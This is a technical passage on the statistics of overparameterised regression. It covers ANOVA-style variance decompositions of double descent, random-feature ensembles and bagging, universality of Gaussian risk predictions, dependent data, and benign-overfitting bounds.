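The subscript P stands for the weights (the model's random parameters), and x is a new input. The noise variance measures how much predictions change when only the label noise changes. The initialisation variance measures how much predictions, averaged over the noise, change with the weights when the training inputs are fixed. The sampling variance measures how much predictions, averaged over both noise and weights, change with the training inputs.

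d'Ascoli and colleagues evaluated these parts with the replica method for ReLU features, n = d, equal signal and noise variances, and a penalty of 10⁻⁵ in their convention. Here are the values in the limit of no penalty, with r² = σ² = 1.

| p/n | Noise | Initialisation | Sampling | Bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 4.53 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 13.9 |
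| 1.1 | 10.4 | 4.48 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| very many | 0.44 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The noise and initialisation variances diverge at p = n. For p > n, the initialisation variance falls to zero in proportion to n/(p − n), and the noise variance falls at the same rate towards 0.44. The sampling variance and the bias have a kink at p = n and then plateau. A larger penalty removes the divergence and smooths the kink.

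d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that double descent comes from the noise and initialisation variances. In their explanation, the first diverges because the model overfits the label noise, and the second because it overfits the part of the signal that its features can't express.

### Why the order matters

These numbers are correct, but the names of the parts can mislead. Take a simpler quantity with two random ingredients,

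Y = P + X + 2PX,

where P and X are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance of Y is 6. Averaging over P leaves X, which has variance 1, so this order attributes 1 to X and the remaining 5 to P. Averaging over X first attributes 1 to P and 5 to X. The term 2PX, with variance 4, depends equally on both ingredients, and whichever ingredient one averages over first gets all of it.

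The same happens in the random-feature model. Averaging over the inputs before the weights turns most of what d'Ascoli and colleagues call initialisation variance into sampling variance, so sampling appears to cause the peak. Adlam and Pennington make the same criticism of an earlier two-way split by Neal and colleagues, who called the diverging part variance due to optimisation.

### The symmetric decomposition

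Adlam and Pennington give each combination of sources its own term, so they don't have to choose an order. In the example with Y, the terms are V_P = 1, V_X = 1 and V_PX = 4. Statisticians call this decomposition an analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

Two conditions uniquely determine the terms. The terms must not depend on the order in which the sources are listed, and for any group S of sources, the variance of E[Y | S] must equal the sum of the terms for all subsets of S. The second condition gives V_P and V_X directly as the variances of E[Y | P] and E[Y | X]. Subtracting both from the variance of E[Y | P, X] gives V_PX, and the terms for larger groups follow in the same way.

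No term can be negative. For two sources, if P′ and X′ are independent copies of P and X,

V_PX = ¼E[Y(P, X) − Y(P′, X) − Y(P, X′) + Y(P′, X′)]².

This interaction term is zero when changing the weights has the same effect for every training set. For Y, the bracket is 2(P − P′)(X − X′), whose mean square is 16, so V_PX is 4.

Three sources give seven terms, but V_ε and V_Pε vanish in the proportional limit. Averaging over the inputs makes all training samples interchangeable, so the averaged prediction depends on the noise only through the mean of the n noise values, which has variance σ²/n.

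The other terms follow from the traces τ₁ and τ₂ of the random-feature model and their derivatives. With u = τ₂/τ₁ and b = (d/n)(1 − u)², Adlam and Pennington's formulas become

- V_P = r²(τ₂′/τ₁′ − u²);
- V_X = r²u²b/(1 − b);
- V_PX = −r²τ₂′/τ₁² − B − V_P − V_X;
- V_Xε = σ²b/(1 − b);
- V_PXε = σ²(−τ₁′/τ₁² − 1) − V_Xε.

Without a penalty, the terms simplify further. Below the threshold, V_P = r²u(1 − u), V_PX = r²up/(n − p) − V_X and V_PXε = σ²p/(n − p) − V_Xε. Above it, V_P + V_PX = r²un/(p − n) and V_PXε = σ²n/(p − n). The terms for the ReLU example with d = 100, n = 300, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2 are as follows.

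| Features p | B | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.201 | 0.247 | 0.023 | 0.201 | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.77 |
| 270 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.008 | 1.461 | 0.061 | 1.739 | 3.43 |
| 330 | 0.021 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 1.339 | 0.064 | 2.000 | 3.54 |
| 600 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.200 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.13 |

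Only V_PX and V_PXε diverge at p = n. V_PX doesn't involve label noise, so the peak exists even without noise. Noise makes the peak higher by adding V_PXε.

Below the threshold, B + V_P = r²u, the error of the best linear predictor from the p features, so V_P is the part of this error that depends on the random draw of features.

The sequential parts are sums of these terms:

- noise variance = V_Xε + V_PXε;
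- initialisation variance = V_P + V_PX;
- sampling variance = V_X.

At p = 330 this gives an initialisation variance of 1.45 and a sampling variance of 0.007. Averaging over the inputs before the weights moves V_PX to the sampling part, which changes the initialisation variance to 0.11 and the sampling variance to 1.35.

### A parallel analysis, with and without tuning

Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reached the same conclusion independently with different mathematics. Their main model is a two-layer linear network. The first layer projects the d inputs onto p ≤ d random orthogonal directions, and ridge regression fits the second. They derive explicit limits for all seven terms and prove that only V_PX and V_PXε diverge as the penalty tends to zero at p = n.

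They also show how tuning affects each term. For p = n = 0.8d, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.09, their formulas give these values.

| Term | λ = 0.01 | Best penalty, λ = 0.3625 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| V_P | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| V_X | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| V_PX | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| V_Xε | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| V_PXε | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Risk | 1.55 | 0.56 |

With the small penalty, the interaction between weights and inputs is larger than all the other variance terms combined. Tuning the penalty reduces it by more than 90%. The bias quadruples, but this increase is much smaller than the reduction in variance.

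Lin and Dobriban found that the risk at the best penalty equals r√B, which is the square root of 0.31 in the table. The relation holds because tuned ridge is asymptotically the Bayes estimate given the projected inputs, which they also prove. The error of a Bayes estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the risk is the average of βᵀx(βᵀx − f̂(x)). The average prediction is (1 − u)βᵀx, so the risk equals r²u, or r√B.

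Tuning removes the peak from the risk but not always from the variance. At the best penalty, Lin and Dobriban prove that the risk and the bias never rise with p, while the variance can rise and then fall. The variance can also have a peak in ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated features, where it is largest at γ = 2·SNR/(SNR + 2) and equals the bias there. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, this is at γ ≈ 1.43. (Their proposition for this case puts the maximum at SNR/(SNR + 1), which contradicts their own result for the two-layer model.)

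### Where the divergence comes from

Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the interaction terms are so large. If the features are Gaussian, a short calculation shows where the divergence comes from. Fix the training inputs and labels, and let only the weights vary. Let F be the n × p matrix of training features and f the vector of p features of a new input x. Let k(x, x′) be the average, over the random weights, of the product of a feature's values at x and x′. Let H be the n × n matrix of k between pairs of training inputs, and h the vector of k between x and each training input.

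The features of the new input are then

f = FᵀH⁻¹h + e,

where e is independent of F, has mean zero, and has variance s² = k(x, x) − hᵀH⁻¹h in each entry. Substituting this into the minimum-norm prediction fᵀFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹y gives

hᵀH⁻¹y + eᵀFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹y.

The first part doesn't depend on the weights and is exactly the prediction of an infinitely wide network. The second averages to zero, and its variance over the weights is

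s²yᵀH⁻¹y/(p − n − 1).

As in linear regression with Gaussian features, the denominator appears because, near p = n, one training sample's features are almost a linear combination of the others'.

The nearly dependent combination varies with both the weights and the inputs. If either changes, the resulting errors point in new directions, so they largely cancel when averaged. V_P and V_X measure what remains after such an average, so they stay finite while the interaction diverges.

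This explanation of the peak applies only to models with random weights. Ordinary linear regression has no random weights to redraw, so the whole variance, σ²p/(n − p), belongs to V_Xε.

A random-feature model can also have a peak of this kind. When p is much larger than n and d, the bump at n = d that d'Ascoli and colleagues described in their work on triple descent comes mainly from V_Xε, which is why averaging over weights hardly reduced it. Adlam and Pennington find that the bump in the neural tangent kernel model near N = n hidden units comes instead from V_P, V_PX and V_PXε, all of which stay finite there.

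### Ensembles on the same data

The decomposition predicts what happens when an analyst trains K networks with different random weights on the same data and averages their predictions. Every term that involves P shrinks by a factor of K, and the risk becomes

B + V_X + V_Xε + (V_P + V_PX + V_PXε)/K.

At p = 330, ten networks reduce the risk from 3.54 to 0.44.

As K grows without limit, the risk beyond the threshold becomes constant in p. In the example it is 0.092 for every p above 300. The calculation for Gaussian features explains this, because the average prediction is hᵀH⁻¹y at any width, so averaging many networks has the same effect as making one network infinitely wide.

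*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) states that, under mild conditions, this equality between an infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model is exact without a penalty, even for features that are far from Gaussian. That seems too strong. Suppose there is one training input, whose random feature w is uniform between −1 and 1, and one test input, whose feature is w³. For a training label y, the infinitely wide model predicts 0.60y, but an infinite ensemble of models with two features each predicts about 0.45y on average. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the number of features in each model, so the equality is a good approximation for wide models.

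Experiments support the approximate version. Dern and colleagues compared the predictions of ensembles to those of very wide single models on California housing data. The predictions differed substantially when each ensemble member had fewer features than samples, and much less when it had more. They saw a similar but less pronounced pattern for neural networks trained on 12,000 samples.

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 images and averaged 20 of them. When they forced the weights to stay close to their initial values, the ensemble's error was roughly flat beyond the threshold. When the weights could move more, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The flat curve is therefore a property of lazy training, and ensembles of networks that learn features can behave differently.

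Dern and colleagues argue that the spread of predictions within an ensemble in general shows how far a finite model's prediction is from that of an infinitely wide one, and so how much extra width would change it. Practitioners often read the spread instead as uncertainty that more data would reduce. For Gaussian features, it is proportional to s², the predictive variance of Gaussian process regression, which does measure uncertainty. But this need not hold for real features. With ReLU features and few input dimensions, for instance, a feature's values on the training inputs can determine its value on a new input, so e is not independent of F.

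### When small members make the better ensemble

Below the threshold, an infinite ensemble differs from an infinitely wide network. The ensemble's risk, B + V_X + V_Xε, equals the risk of ridge regression on the d original inputs with effective ridge κ = u/(1 − u). Using fewer features per member increases u and therefore κ, so it has the same effect as a stronger ridge penalty.

This penalty can help when the labels are noisy. With n = d and r² = σ² = 1, the infinite ensemble has its lowest risk, 0.618, at p ≈ 0.61n, compared with 0.727 beyond the threshold. Tuned ridge regression on the inputs also reaches 0.618. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw this dip in their curves and noted that underparameterised members do better on small, noisy data sets. For an infinite ensemble without a penalty, the dip appears when the SNR is below a critical value, which is about 2.75 for the ReLU, because the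 infinitely wide network then shrinks its fit too little.

The noise level also determines whether ensembling can replace tuning. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that an infinite ensemble with almost no penalty always beat a single network with the best penalty. They used n = d and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 in standard deviations, or 100 in variances. At an SNR of 1, a very wide single network with the best penalty has an error of 0.618, lower than the untuned ensemble's 0.727 beyond the threshold.

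### New data and the best use of a computing budget

Bagging averages over training sets instead of weights. In Adlam and Pennington's idealised version, the analyst has k_D independent training sets and k_P independent sets of weights, trains a model on every combination, and averages all the predictions. The bias doesn't change, and the variance terms shrink as follows:

- V_P by a factor of k_P;
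- V_X, V_ε and V_Xε by a factor of k_D;
- V_PX, V_Pε and V_PXε by a factor of k_Pk_D.

Averaging over either training sets or random weights therefore removes the peak. In the example at p = 330, averaging over ten training sets with one set of weights gives a risk of 0.47, close to the 0.44 from averaging over ten sets of weights with one training set. Simulations by Adlam and Pennington with n = 16,384 and d = 8,192 agree with these rules.

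If the budget allows a fixed number of fits k_Pk_D, the interaction terms are the same however the analyst divides it. Only the other terms matter, and the best ratio is

k_D/k_P = (V_X + V_ε + V_Xε)/V_P.

In the example this is 0.18 at p = 100, so an analyst with 100 fits should use about 23 sets of weights and 4 training sets. At p = 3,000 it is 7.4, and the same number of fits should be split into about 4 sets of weights and 27 training sets.

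This calculation includes the amount of computation but not the amount of data. An analyst with ten independent training sets of 300 samples each would usually get a lower risk by pooling them. At p = 330, a single fit to all 3,000 samples has a risk of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the average of ten separate fits.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also analyse splitting one data set, which is a fairer test. They divide the n samples into K equal parts and train a separate model on each. All the variance then shrinks by a factor of K, but each model has less data. For very wide networks with n = d and K = 2, splitting lowers the risk from 0.73 to 0.65 when r² = σ² = 1. When σ² is 0.01, it raises the risk from 0.29 to 0.52, because the extra bias outweighs the reduction in variance.

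### One large model or several small ones

An ensemble of K models uses K times as many features as one of its members, so a fairer comparison fixes the total number of features M. Without a penalty, the risk above that of an infinitely wide network is

(r²u + σ²)n/(M − Kn)

when each member has M/K > n features. It is lowest at K = 1, but K hardly matters when M is much larger than Kn. In the example with M = 6,000, one model has a risk of 0.110, two models 0.111 and ten models 0.127.

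Near the threshold, the ensemble can instead have the lower risk. An ensemble of two models with 150 features each has a risk of 0.49, but a single model with 300 features is exactly at p = n, where the risk is infinite. d'Ascoli and colleagues observed this reversal for small fixed penalties and pointed out that the ensemble also takes less computation to fit, since it inverts smaller matrices.

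Tuning the penalty removes the exception. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that, at the best penalty, dividing a fixed number of features among more models always raises the predicted risk. They also show that adding models, features per model or samples lowers it. Their results allow general feature covariances but assume that Gaussian projections can replace the random features, which has been rigorously proved only for a single model. Their decomposition averages over the weights and holds the training set fixed, so their bias term includes V_X, V_Xε and the noise in the test labels.

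Ruben and colleagues found in experiments with ReLU features on CIFAR-10 images that adding samples or features usually helped more than adding models to the ensemble. They conclude that the part of the error that ensembling cannot reduce dominates on that task.

### Subsamples of the same data

In practice, bagging reuses one data set, so the models share some training samples. Analysis of variance can account for this overlap by treating each sample as a separate source of randomness, an approach that goes back to Hoeffding and works at finite n. Suppose we train a base model on every subset of m samples from n independent samples and average the predictions. Averaging multiplies the part of the base model's variance that comes from interactions among j samples by C(m, j)/C(n, j), where C counts combinations. This factor is roughly (m/n)ʲ for small j. With m = n/2, averaging halves the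 contribution of single samples and reduces that of three-way interactions to about an eighth. *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging* (2026) develops this kind of decomposition for general base models, motivated partly by overparameterised ones.

*Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) studies a related quantity, the change in a bagged least-squares fit after removing one sample or one feature. For uncorrelated features, it derives exact limits as the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion, and splits them into label-noise and signal terms. Subsampling changes the ratio of features to samples in each fit, which moves the effective interpolation threshold. Bagging then averages away the instability of the individual fits.

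## Which data the formulas describe, and where Gaussian predictions fail

The risk formulas for linear regression depend on the features only through their covariance matrix Σ. Real features may be skewed, discrete or bounded, and may depend on one another in ways Σ doesn't capture. The ridge formulas often hold anyway, but some simple distributions with the same covariance change the risk by a factor of four.

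### What each assumption does

The standard theorems assume that each input is a linear mixture xᵢ = Σ^{1/2}zᵢ, where zᵢ has independent entries, that the samples are independent, and that the noise is independent of the inputs. The leave-one-out derivation uses each assumption in a particular step.

Independence between samples lets the derivation treat A₋ᵢ, the matrix without sample i, as fixed while averaging over xᵢ.

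Independence between the entries of zᵢ keeps the quadratic form zᵢᵀMzᵢ close to its mean, Tr(M). If the entries have fourth moment m₄, the variance of this quadratic form is

2Tr(M²) + (m₄ − 3) Σⱼ Mⱼⱼ².

The last term is zero for Gaussian entries, where m₄ = 3, and at most of order p for other entries, so the quadratic form stays about as close to its mean as in the Gaussian case. This is why Hastie and colleagues require some moment of order above 4 to be finite. They require finite moments of every order only to get stronger probability bounds at finite n.

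Their theorems also assume that the eigenvalues of Σ are bounded and do not accumulate near zero. Otherwise, the number of directions with appreciable variance could be close to n even when p is not, and the risk could peak at that p.

Noise that is independent of the inputs has no cross term with the bias and contributes σ² times a trace to the risk. This simplification fails when the noise level depends on the input, as in the earlier two-feature example, where a second sample raised the tuned risk.

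### Non-Gaussian features with the same risk

Universality means that the limiting risk depends on the feature distribution only through its means and covariances. If it holds, Gaussian features with the same means and covariances as the real ones give the same limiting risk. The theorems above prove this for linear mixtures of independent entries.

Hastie and colleagues also prove it for random features φ(wⱼᵀx), which are far from independent. The activation is "purely nonlinear", meaning that φ(G) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with G when G is standard normal. An example is φ(u) = 1.66(|u| − 0.80), for which φ(G) also has variance 1.

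With p = 400 and d = 100, all 400 features are functions of the same 100 numbers. If φ is quadratic, about 2d features determine the input up to sign, and so determine the rest. Yet the features are almost uncorrelated, and for γ > 1 the limiting bias and variance are exactly those of independent features. The theorem assumes that the labels are linear in the features, that β has no preferred direction, and that the penalty goes to zero after n, p and d grow.

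For ridge regression with other activations, Mei and Montanari's formula already confirms the Gaussian model that replaces the nonlinear remainder with noise. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the Gaussian model also gives the same training and test errors for other convex losses, such as the logistic loss. They assume Gaussian inputs and weights, a smooth loss, a strongly convex penalty, and a smooth activation with φ(−u) = −φ(u). The ReLU doesn't satisfy the last condition, but its results in their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600 closely matched the Gaussian prediction, and they regard the condition as a limitation of the proof.

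### Swapping one sample at a time

Many universality proofs replace the original samples with Gaussian ones, one by one, and bound the total change. For ridge regression the argument is short. Adding a sample x to A₋ᵢ changes the trace of the inverse matrix by

−(xᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²x/n) / (1 + xᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹x/n).

The result depends on x only through two quadratic forms. Each form is within about 1/√n of the same value whether x is the original sample or its Gaussian replacement, so one swap changes the trace by about 1/√n. All n swaps change it by at most about √n. The trace is of order p, so the relative change goes to zero. *Asymptotics of Linear Regression with Linearly Dependent Data* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses this argument in a more general setting.

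Other losses have no explicit inverse matrix, so Hu and Lu track the minimum of the training objective instead. Let b₋ᵢ be the coefficients fitted without sample i. Adding a sample with features x and label y raises the minimum by approximately

min over z of ℓ(y, z) + (z − xᵀb₋ᵢ)²/(2q),

which is the same one-dimensional problem that the replica method produced. Since b₋ᵢ doesn't depend on x, the prediction xᵀb₋ᵢ is a sum of many small terms. By a version of the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian, as long as no single coefficient is too large. A swap therefore makes very little difference on average.

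This proves universality for the training objective, but proving it for the test error takes one more step. Hu and Lu add a small multiple of bᵀΣb to the objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to that multiple is the value of bᵀΣb at the fitted coefficients. They find the fit's correlation with the true function in the same way, and these two quantities determine the test error.

Han and Xu (2023), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, extend universality from the risk to the distribution of the whole estimated coefficient vector β̂. They show that β̂ behaves like the ridge estimate in the equivalent sequence model, even at zero penalty when p > n. Their proof requires that the error β̂ − β not be concentrated in a few coordinates. They establish this for all but a tiny fraction of possible β.

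### Uncorrelated features with a different risk

Quadratic forms can fail to concentrate even when the features are uncorrelated. In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Saeed and Montanari (2022) use a distribution in which each input is a randomly chosen standard basis vector multiplied by √p and a random sign. The features have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but only one is nonzero in each input. The quadratic form xᵀMx is therefore p times a single diagonal entry of M instead of a sum over all the diagonal entries.

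The least-squares risk is easy to work out for this distribution because each sample gives information about exactly one coefficient. For large n and p, the number of samples per coefficient follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/γ. Least squares estimates a coefficient as zero if it has no samples, and otherwise as an average of noisy measurements. The average bias is r²e^(−1/γ), and the risk stays finite at p = n. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the risk there is 2.3, whereas the Gaussian formula gives infinity.

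Concentration also fails when all the features of a sample share a random scale, which is a more realistic problem. Let xᵢ = sᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is a standard normal vector and sᵢ is an independent random number with E sᵢ² = 1. The quadratic form xᵢᵀMxᵢ is then close to sᵢ²Tr(M), which varies from sample to sample however large p is.

For p > n, rescaling the inputs doesn't change the space they span, so the bias is still r²(1 − 1/γ). But an exact fit must satisfy gᵢᵀ(β̂ − β) = εᵢ/sᵢ, so samples with a small scale have their noise amplified. The variance becomes

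σ²E[1/s²]/(γ − 1).

The factor E[1/s²] is never below 1, so a random scale can only increase the interpolator's risk.

With heavy-tailed features, the risk depends on whether the features share a common scale. In this example, each feature follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. If the features are independent, they satisfy the moment condition of Hastie and colleagues, and the usual formula applies. If they share a common scale, as in the multivariate t distribution, each feature has the same distribution and the features remain uncorrelated, but the variance term of the risk is 5/3 times as large. The table gives the minimum-norm risk for r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

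| Features (uncorrelated, variance 1) | γ = 1.1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 10.45 | 3.50 |
| Independent Student's t | 10.45 | 3.50 |
| Purely nonlinear random features | 10.45 | 3.50 |
| Student's t with a common scale | 17.1 | 4.17 |
| Random coordinate axes | 2.48 | 3.38 |

The leave-one-out argument still works when all the entries of a sample share a random scale s. In the equivalent of A⁻¹, the factor 1/(1 + q) becomes the average of s²/(1 + s²q) over s. The risk then depends on the whole distribution of s, so it can't be predicted from Σ alone.

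### Losses other than squared error

For a general loss, universality can fail even when the features are independent. Saeed and Montanari give an example in which each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss of a prediction t is |1 − |t|| for |t| up to 2 and 1 for larger |t|, and the coefficient vector must have length 1. Putting all the weight on one feature makes every prediction +1 or −1, so the training loss is zero. With Gaussian features and enough samples per feature, no coefficient vector of length 1 brings the training loss close to zero.

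Their theorem shows that this is essentially the only way for the minimum training loss to differ. They define a domain of Gaussianity, a set of coefficient vectors b for which xᵀb is approximately Gaussian. For independent features, this can be the set of vectors of bounded length whose largest entry tends to zero. If the true coefficients and all vectors allowed in the fit lie in such a domain, the minimum training loss is universal, even for non-convex losses. The proof gradually rotates the whole data matrix into a Gaussian one instead of swapping samples.

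Universality of the test error requires further conditions. For models that can interpolate, Saeed and Montanari show that the lowest test error among all exact fits is universal under a continuity condition. They also ran a non-convex simulation with n = 200, fitting a tanh output to random features and to neural tangent features. The training and test errors closely matched those for Gaussian features with the same covariance.

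Yaakoubi and colleagues study what happens when the fitted coefficients lie outside the domain of Gaussianity. According to their analysis, the prediction on a new input behaves like

xᵀμ + αg,

where μ is the average of the fitted coefficient vector over training sets, g is an independent standard normal variable and α² measures the fluctuations of the fit. The second term is always Gaussian, so the prediction is Gaussian only if xᵀμ is. If μ has one dominant entry, xᵀμ keeps roughly the shape of that feature's distribution.

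Whether a Gaussian model with the same means and covariances as the data predicts the right error depends on the loss. Squared error involves only averages of products of two quantities, so matching means and covariances is enough. The average absolute error can still differ. For example, a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable, so its average square is also 1, but its average absolute value is 1, compared with 0.80 for the normal variable.

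Yaakoubi and colleagues demonstrate this with n = 50, p = 30, independent features with two-peaked distributions, and the loss (1 − η)(t − y)² + η|t − y|. Gaussian features give the correct test error at η = 0, even though the predictions are visibly non-Gaussian, but not for η > 0. The analysis depends on the same unproved comparison principle as the group's ridge formula, and the result for the full distribution of predictions also assumes that the fitted coefficients are asymptotically Gaussian. The simulations support both the theory and the failure of the Gaussian prediction.

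The same equations suggest why ridge regression can be predictable even when the labels aren't a linear function of the features plus independent noise. With squared loss, every average in the equations depends only on the joint means and covariances of the features and label. The data must still satisfy the concentration assumption, which fails when a common factor multiplying all of a sample's features varies strongly between samples.

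### Tests on real data

Loureiro and colleagues tested their Gaussian model on real data sets. In several cases it captured the learning curves, which plot error against the number of samples, for kernel regression and classification. The features included random projections, scattering transforms (fixed wavelet filters) and features learned by multi-layer networks. So learned features can also behave like Gaussian ones once training has fixed them.

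In *More Than a Toy* (2022), Wei, Hu and Steinhardt tested random matrix theory on kernels from large trained image networks. They found that generalised cross-validation accurately predicted the risk of kernel regression, even in overparameterised settings. This is an easier test than predicting the risk from Σ and β, because cross-validation uses the training labels and doesn't require estimating Σ or β.

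Yaakoubi and colleagues found a clear failure of the Gaussian prediction on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on the raw pixels to separate the digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Its scores were far from Gaussian, and its performance on the images differed substantially from that on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Their corrected theory matched both the scores and the performance.

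Clustered data naturally produce this kind of failure. Suppose each input is a class centre plus Gaussian noise. A useful classifier must separate the centres, so xᵀμ takes different typical values in different classes, and its distribution has several peaks. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that in such models the non-Gaussian part of the score comes entirely from the structured component of the input, here the class centres. The MNIST result therefore doesn't contradict the successful tests, because Gaussian predictions of classification error depend on the shape of the score distribution, which is closer to Gaussian for some features and tasks than for others.

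### Dependent samples

Observations from consecutive days or neighbouring places are rarely independent. Moniri and Hassani model them as X = AZB, where Z has independent sub-Gaussian entries, the n × n matrix A mixes the samples, and the p × p matrix B mixes the features. They assume independent noise and coefficients with no preferred direction, and study the squared distance ‖β̂ − β‖², which equals the risk when Σ = I.

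Replacing Z with a Gaussian matrix of the same mean and variance provably doesn't change the limiting error, but the limit depends on the eigenvalues of both AᵀA and BᵀB. A diagonal A gives each sample its own scale, so this framework includes the common-scale model with bounded scales. In that model, the limiting error depends on the distribution of the scales.

The best penalty is σ²γ/r² for every A and B, the same as for independent samples. With Gaussian noise and Gaussian coefficients, ridge regression with this penalty is the Bayes estimate for any given X, however the inputs were generated.

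Dependence between samples can move the peak. If every input appears twice, for example, X has only n/2 distinct rows, and the minimum-norm risk peaks at p = n/2 instead of p = n. Dependence also affects how an analyst should choose the penalty from data, so *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* proposes a modified generalised cross-validation for correlated Gaussian samples.

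### Correlated and unequal errors

The errors can also be correlated, or have different variances. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow the error vector ε to have any covariance matrix Ω, as long as ε is independent of X. For p > n, they prove that the variance of the minimum-norm solution, averaged over X, is

(Tr(Ω)/n) · E Tr((XᵀX)⁺Σ).

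This is the usual expression with σ² replaced by the average error variance. Correlations between the errors have no effect, and the bias doesn't depend on the errors. The result is exact for any n and p.

The proof uses a symmetry between samples. Lee and Lee assume that multiplying X on the left by any fixed rotation leaves its distribution unchanged, which is true for independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero. Rotating X has the same effect on the variance as rotating Ω, so one can average Ω over all rotations, which gives Tr(Ω)/n times the identity matrix.

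For example, if each error is 0.6 times the previous one plus an independent shock of variance 0.64, then every error has variance 0.64/(1 − 0.36) = 1, and the expected risk is the same as for independent errors of variance 1. Simulations with n = 500 and p = 1000 agreed with the theory for a range of such processes.

Lee and Lee also tested the idea on wages from the 2018 American Community Survey. They sorted white men in California with at least a bachelor's degree into 1,415 groups by age, type of degree and field of study, and predicted each group's average log hourly wage. Their seven models had 209 to 2,182 regressors. They added artificial noise to the training data and varied how much of it was shared within clusters, while keeping its total variance fixed. The test error showed double descent, and the curves for different amounts of clustering were almost identical, especially for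 p > n. The regressors were indicator variables and their interactions, which lack the rotational symmetry the theorem assumes, so the result seems to hold approximately under weaker conditions.

Han and Xu relax the noise assumptions in a different way. They note that their results extend to some heavy-tailed or weakly dependent errors, because their proof uses only a few high-probability properties of the error vector.

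If the inputs and the errors are both dependent across samples, the trace of Ω may not be enough to determine the risk. Suppose again that every input appears twice. The fit averages the two errors in each pair, which halves their variance if they are independent but not if they are identical. The variance part of the risk is therefore twice as large with identical errors, although Tr(Ω) is the same. Time series often have both kinds of dependence, so the result of Lee and Lee applies to them only when the inputs are close to independent over time.

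## Why exact formulas and finite-sample bounds are hard to compare

Other work proves finite-sample bounds on the risk of the same estimators. Much of it concerns benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and its risk still tends to zero. Both the exact formulas and the bounds cover the minimum-norm interpolator with a general feature covariance Σ, and both show that interpolation does little harm when the features have many low-variance directions. But the theorems are stated so differently that it is hard to tell whether the formulas and the bounds give risks of the same size.

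### The benign-overfitting bounds

If the eigenvalues of Σ are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the tail is the set of directions after the first k. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, motivate the split with two simple cases. With only k features and many more samples, ordinary least squares has a variance of about σ²k/n. With far more than n weak features, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so XXᵀ is close to T·I, where T is the sum of the eigenvalues. The shortest vector that fits the noise ε is then about Xᵀε/T, which has a prediction variance of σ²n(s₁² + s₂² + …)/T². This vector spreads the noise over so many directions that it hardly affects a new prediction.

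A covariance with k strong directions and a long tail combines the two cases, and the variances add up. Let Tₖ = sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + … be the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, define two effective ranks of the tail:

rₖ = Tₖ/sₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = Tₖ²/(sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …).

If all the tail eigenvalues are equal, both ranks equal the number of tail directions. Otherwise they are smaller, and rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ². For example, one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 give r₀ = 2 and R₀ = 3.96, although there are 101 directions.

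The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues involves constants b, c and c₁, all above 1, that depend only on how heavy the tails of the feature distribution are. Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn. If k\* is at least n/c₁, or no such k exists, the expected risk is at least σ²/c. Otherwise, for Gaussian noise, the risk is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than the sum of

- a signal term, c‖β‖²s₁ times the largest of √(r₀/n), r₀/n and √(log(1/δ)/n);
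- a noise term, c log(1/δ) σ²(k\*/n + n/R_k\*).

The expected risk is also at least (σ²/c)(k\*/n + n/R_k\*), so the noise term has the right size up to constants and the factor log(1/δ). That factor appears because the theorem bounds the risk for the noise actually drawn, while the exact formulas average over the noise.

The condition rₖ ≥ bn ensures that the tail behaves like the second simple case. The eigenvalues of the tail's contribution to XXᵀ average about Tₖ, but the largest is at least about n·sₖ₊₁, so the contribution can be close to a multiple of the identity only if Tₖ is well above n·sₖ₊₁.

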